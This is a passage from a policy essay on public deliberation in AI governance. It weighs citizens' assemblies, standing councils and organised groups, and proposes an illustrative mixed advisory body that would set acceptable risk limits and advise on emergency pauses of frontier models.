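Much of the evidence about frontier models is classified or commercially sensitive. SB 1047 would have restricted public access to full safety plans and audit reports, partly because publishing them could threaten public safety. But citizens can decide how much risk to accept without learning how to carry out an attack. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame the failure of several AI bills on Senator Chuck Schumer's nine closed forums on AI, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals. They also note that the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 held public hearings even though it dealt with national security. That commission was examining a past event, so it is a better model for reviewing decisions than for judging a weakness that attackers could still use.

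Assemblies also take a long time to recruit and inform. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries took three months to agree on 23 recommendations about democracy (The Brussels Times, *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, November 2026). That is fast enough to set values but far too slow for an emergency. A standing body such as Frazier's council would already have trained members when a question arose. Another option, which Davies describes in *OpenGovHub discussion*, is an expert group with money to commission discussions from existing assemblies. It could, for example, ask a standing climate assembly about AI's environmental effects. Both options save time, but a standing body's members may come to think like the specialists they meet every month, and a borrowed assembly may know little about AI.

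A global assembly would have trouble representing the world. With 150 seats allocated by population, each seat would represent about 55 million people. China and India would get about 26 seats each and the United States about six, while most countries would be too small to be sure of one. Giving every country one seat would repeat the inequality of ICANN's election. Landemore's national assemblies would partly solve this, because people in a country without a seat could still send recommendations. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a permanent global assembly, starting with climate. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign this assembly supports, calls for both community assemblies and global discussions to become part of international AI governance. Local meetings can reach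 people a global lottery would miss, but somebody still has to summarise what they said.

Whoever sets the question, prepares the briefings or writes the summaries can steer the answer. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would prepare the training material, and CAISI would probably vet it. CAISI would also assess the drafts and decide when new capabilities justified recalling the council. The signature route partly addresses this problem because a campaign could get a draft onto the list without a company's help, much as members' endorsements put outsiders on ICANN's ballot. Letting the council recall itself, change the question and choose some of its own witnesses would go further. Landemore suggests using several AI models for her first tier, so that differences between their outputs are recorded, but she admits that a few companies would still control them all.

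A more basic objection is that the focus on assemblies neglects people who organise around a shared problem. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that supporters of random selection treat politics as a discussion among disinterested individuals. In practice, people form their views in groups, and they compromise because they expect to deal with each other again. One example is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to include patients and donors' families. They took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition of churches, mosques, childcare workers and others in Minnesota, which helped pass a package of social legislation in 2023 when its allies had a one-vote majority in the state senate.

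An assembly disbands when its work is done, so its members can't keep pressing a government that ignores them, whereas a trade union can. This is a strong objection to replacing organised groups with assemblies but a weaker one to using both, and *AI and Democratic Publics* accepts that occasional deliberation can supplement ordinary politics. Organised groups also leave people out. A call-centre worker without a union has no organisation to speak for them but could still be selected for an assembly by lottery.

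### An illustrative specification for a mixed body

The design below illustrates how one country could combine these answers. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its numbers are only starting points. The body would advise ministers, who would make the decisions.

| | Specialists | Citizens | Organised groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 12 | 60 | 8, without a vote |
| Task | Judge technical evidence and advise in emergencies | Set acceptable risk and emergency limits; review past decisions | Propose questions, challenge evidence and publish replies |
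| Selection | A committee named in law offers two names per seat; the minister fills half the seats and parliament fills half by a two-thirds vote | Lottery, with quotas for age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI | Trade unions, consumer and civil rights groups, businesses that use AI, and AI developers choose two each |
| Term | Six years, not renewable; four seats change every two years | One year; 30 seats change every six months | Three years, renewable once |
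| Removal | By a tribunal, for misconduct, an undisclosed conflict or long absence | The same | By the groups that chose them |
| Information | All test records and the model itself, under a duty of secrecy | Public evidence and a summary of the secret evidence | Public evidence |

The specialists and the citizens would meet and vote separately, so readers could see where they disagreed. Specialists could not work for an AI developer, hold its shares or take its contracts. Four of the 12 specialist seats would change every two years, and the minister would fill two of them each time, which limits the minister to four choices in a four-year term. A government with a two-thirds majority in parliament could choose more, and could also repeal the law.

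The public elects none of the members. Voters already choose the parliament that fills half the specialist seats and holds the minister to account, and a separate election might attract as few voters as elections to Saskatchewan's health boards did. However, voters could not remove an individual member they disliked.

At the Swiss AI assembly's rate, the lottery would take 5,250 invitations to fill each intake of 30 citizens. But a year's service is a much greater commitment than the Swiss assembly's four days, so fewer people might volunteer. If only 1% did, instead of 2.5%, the organisers would need to send about 13,300 letters to have as many volunteers per seat. Pay, childcare and a legal right to time off work would help people take part.

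Six citizens, chosen by lot from those who pass a security check, would compare the secret evidence with its summary and state publicly whether the summary was fair. The security service could misuse the check to exclude awkward people, so the body would publish how many people the service had rejected.

Three specialists would always be on call. In an emergency they would advise the minister within 24 hours, applying the limits the citizens had set, and could recommend a pause of up to 14 days. Extending the pause would require advice from all 12 specialists. The next intake of 30 citizens would then review what happened. They would have joined after the event, so they would not be judging limits they had set themselves.

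The government would have 60 days to answer each recommendation in writing, or seven days after an emergency. It would have to accept, change or reject each one, give reasons, and report its progress to parliament six months later. Any member, including non-voting members, could ask a court to order the government to give an overdue answer, but the court could not decide whether the government's policy was right.

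In the earlier example, specialists estimated a model's risk at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200, and citizens set a limit of 1 in 1,000. If the citizens had also required a developer to show that the whole range was below the limit, the body would advise against release. The developers' representatives could publish an objection, and the minister could still allow the release. But the minister would have to say whether the government rejected the specialists' estimate, the citizens' limit or the standard of proof.
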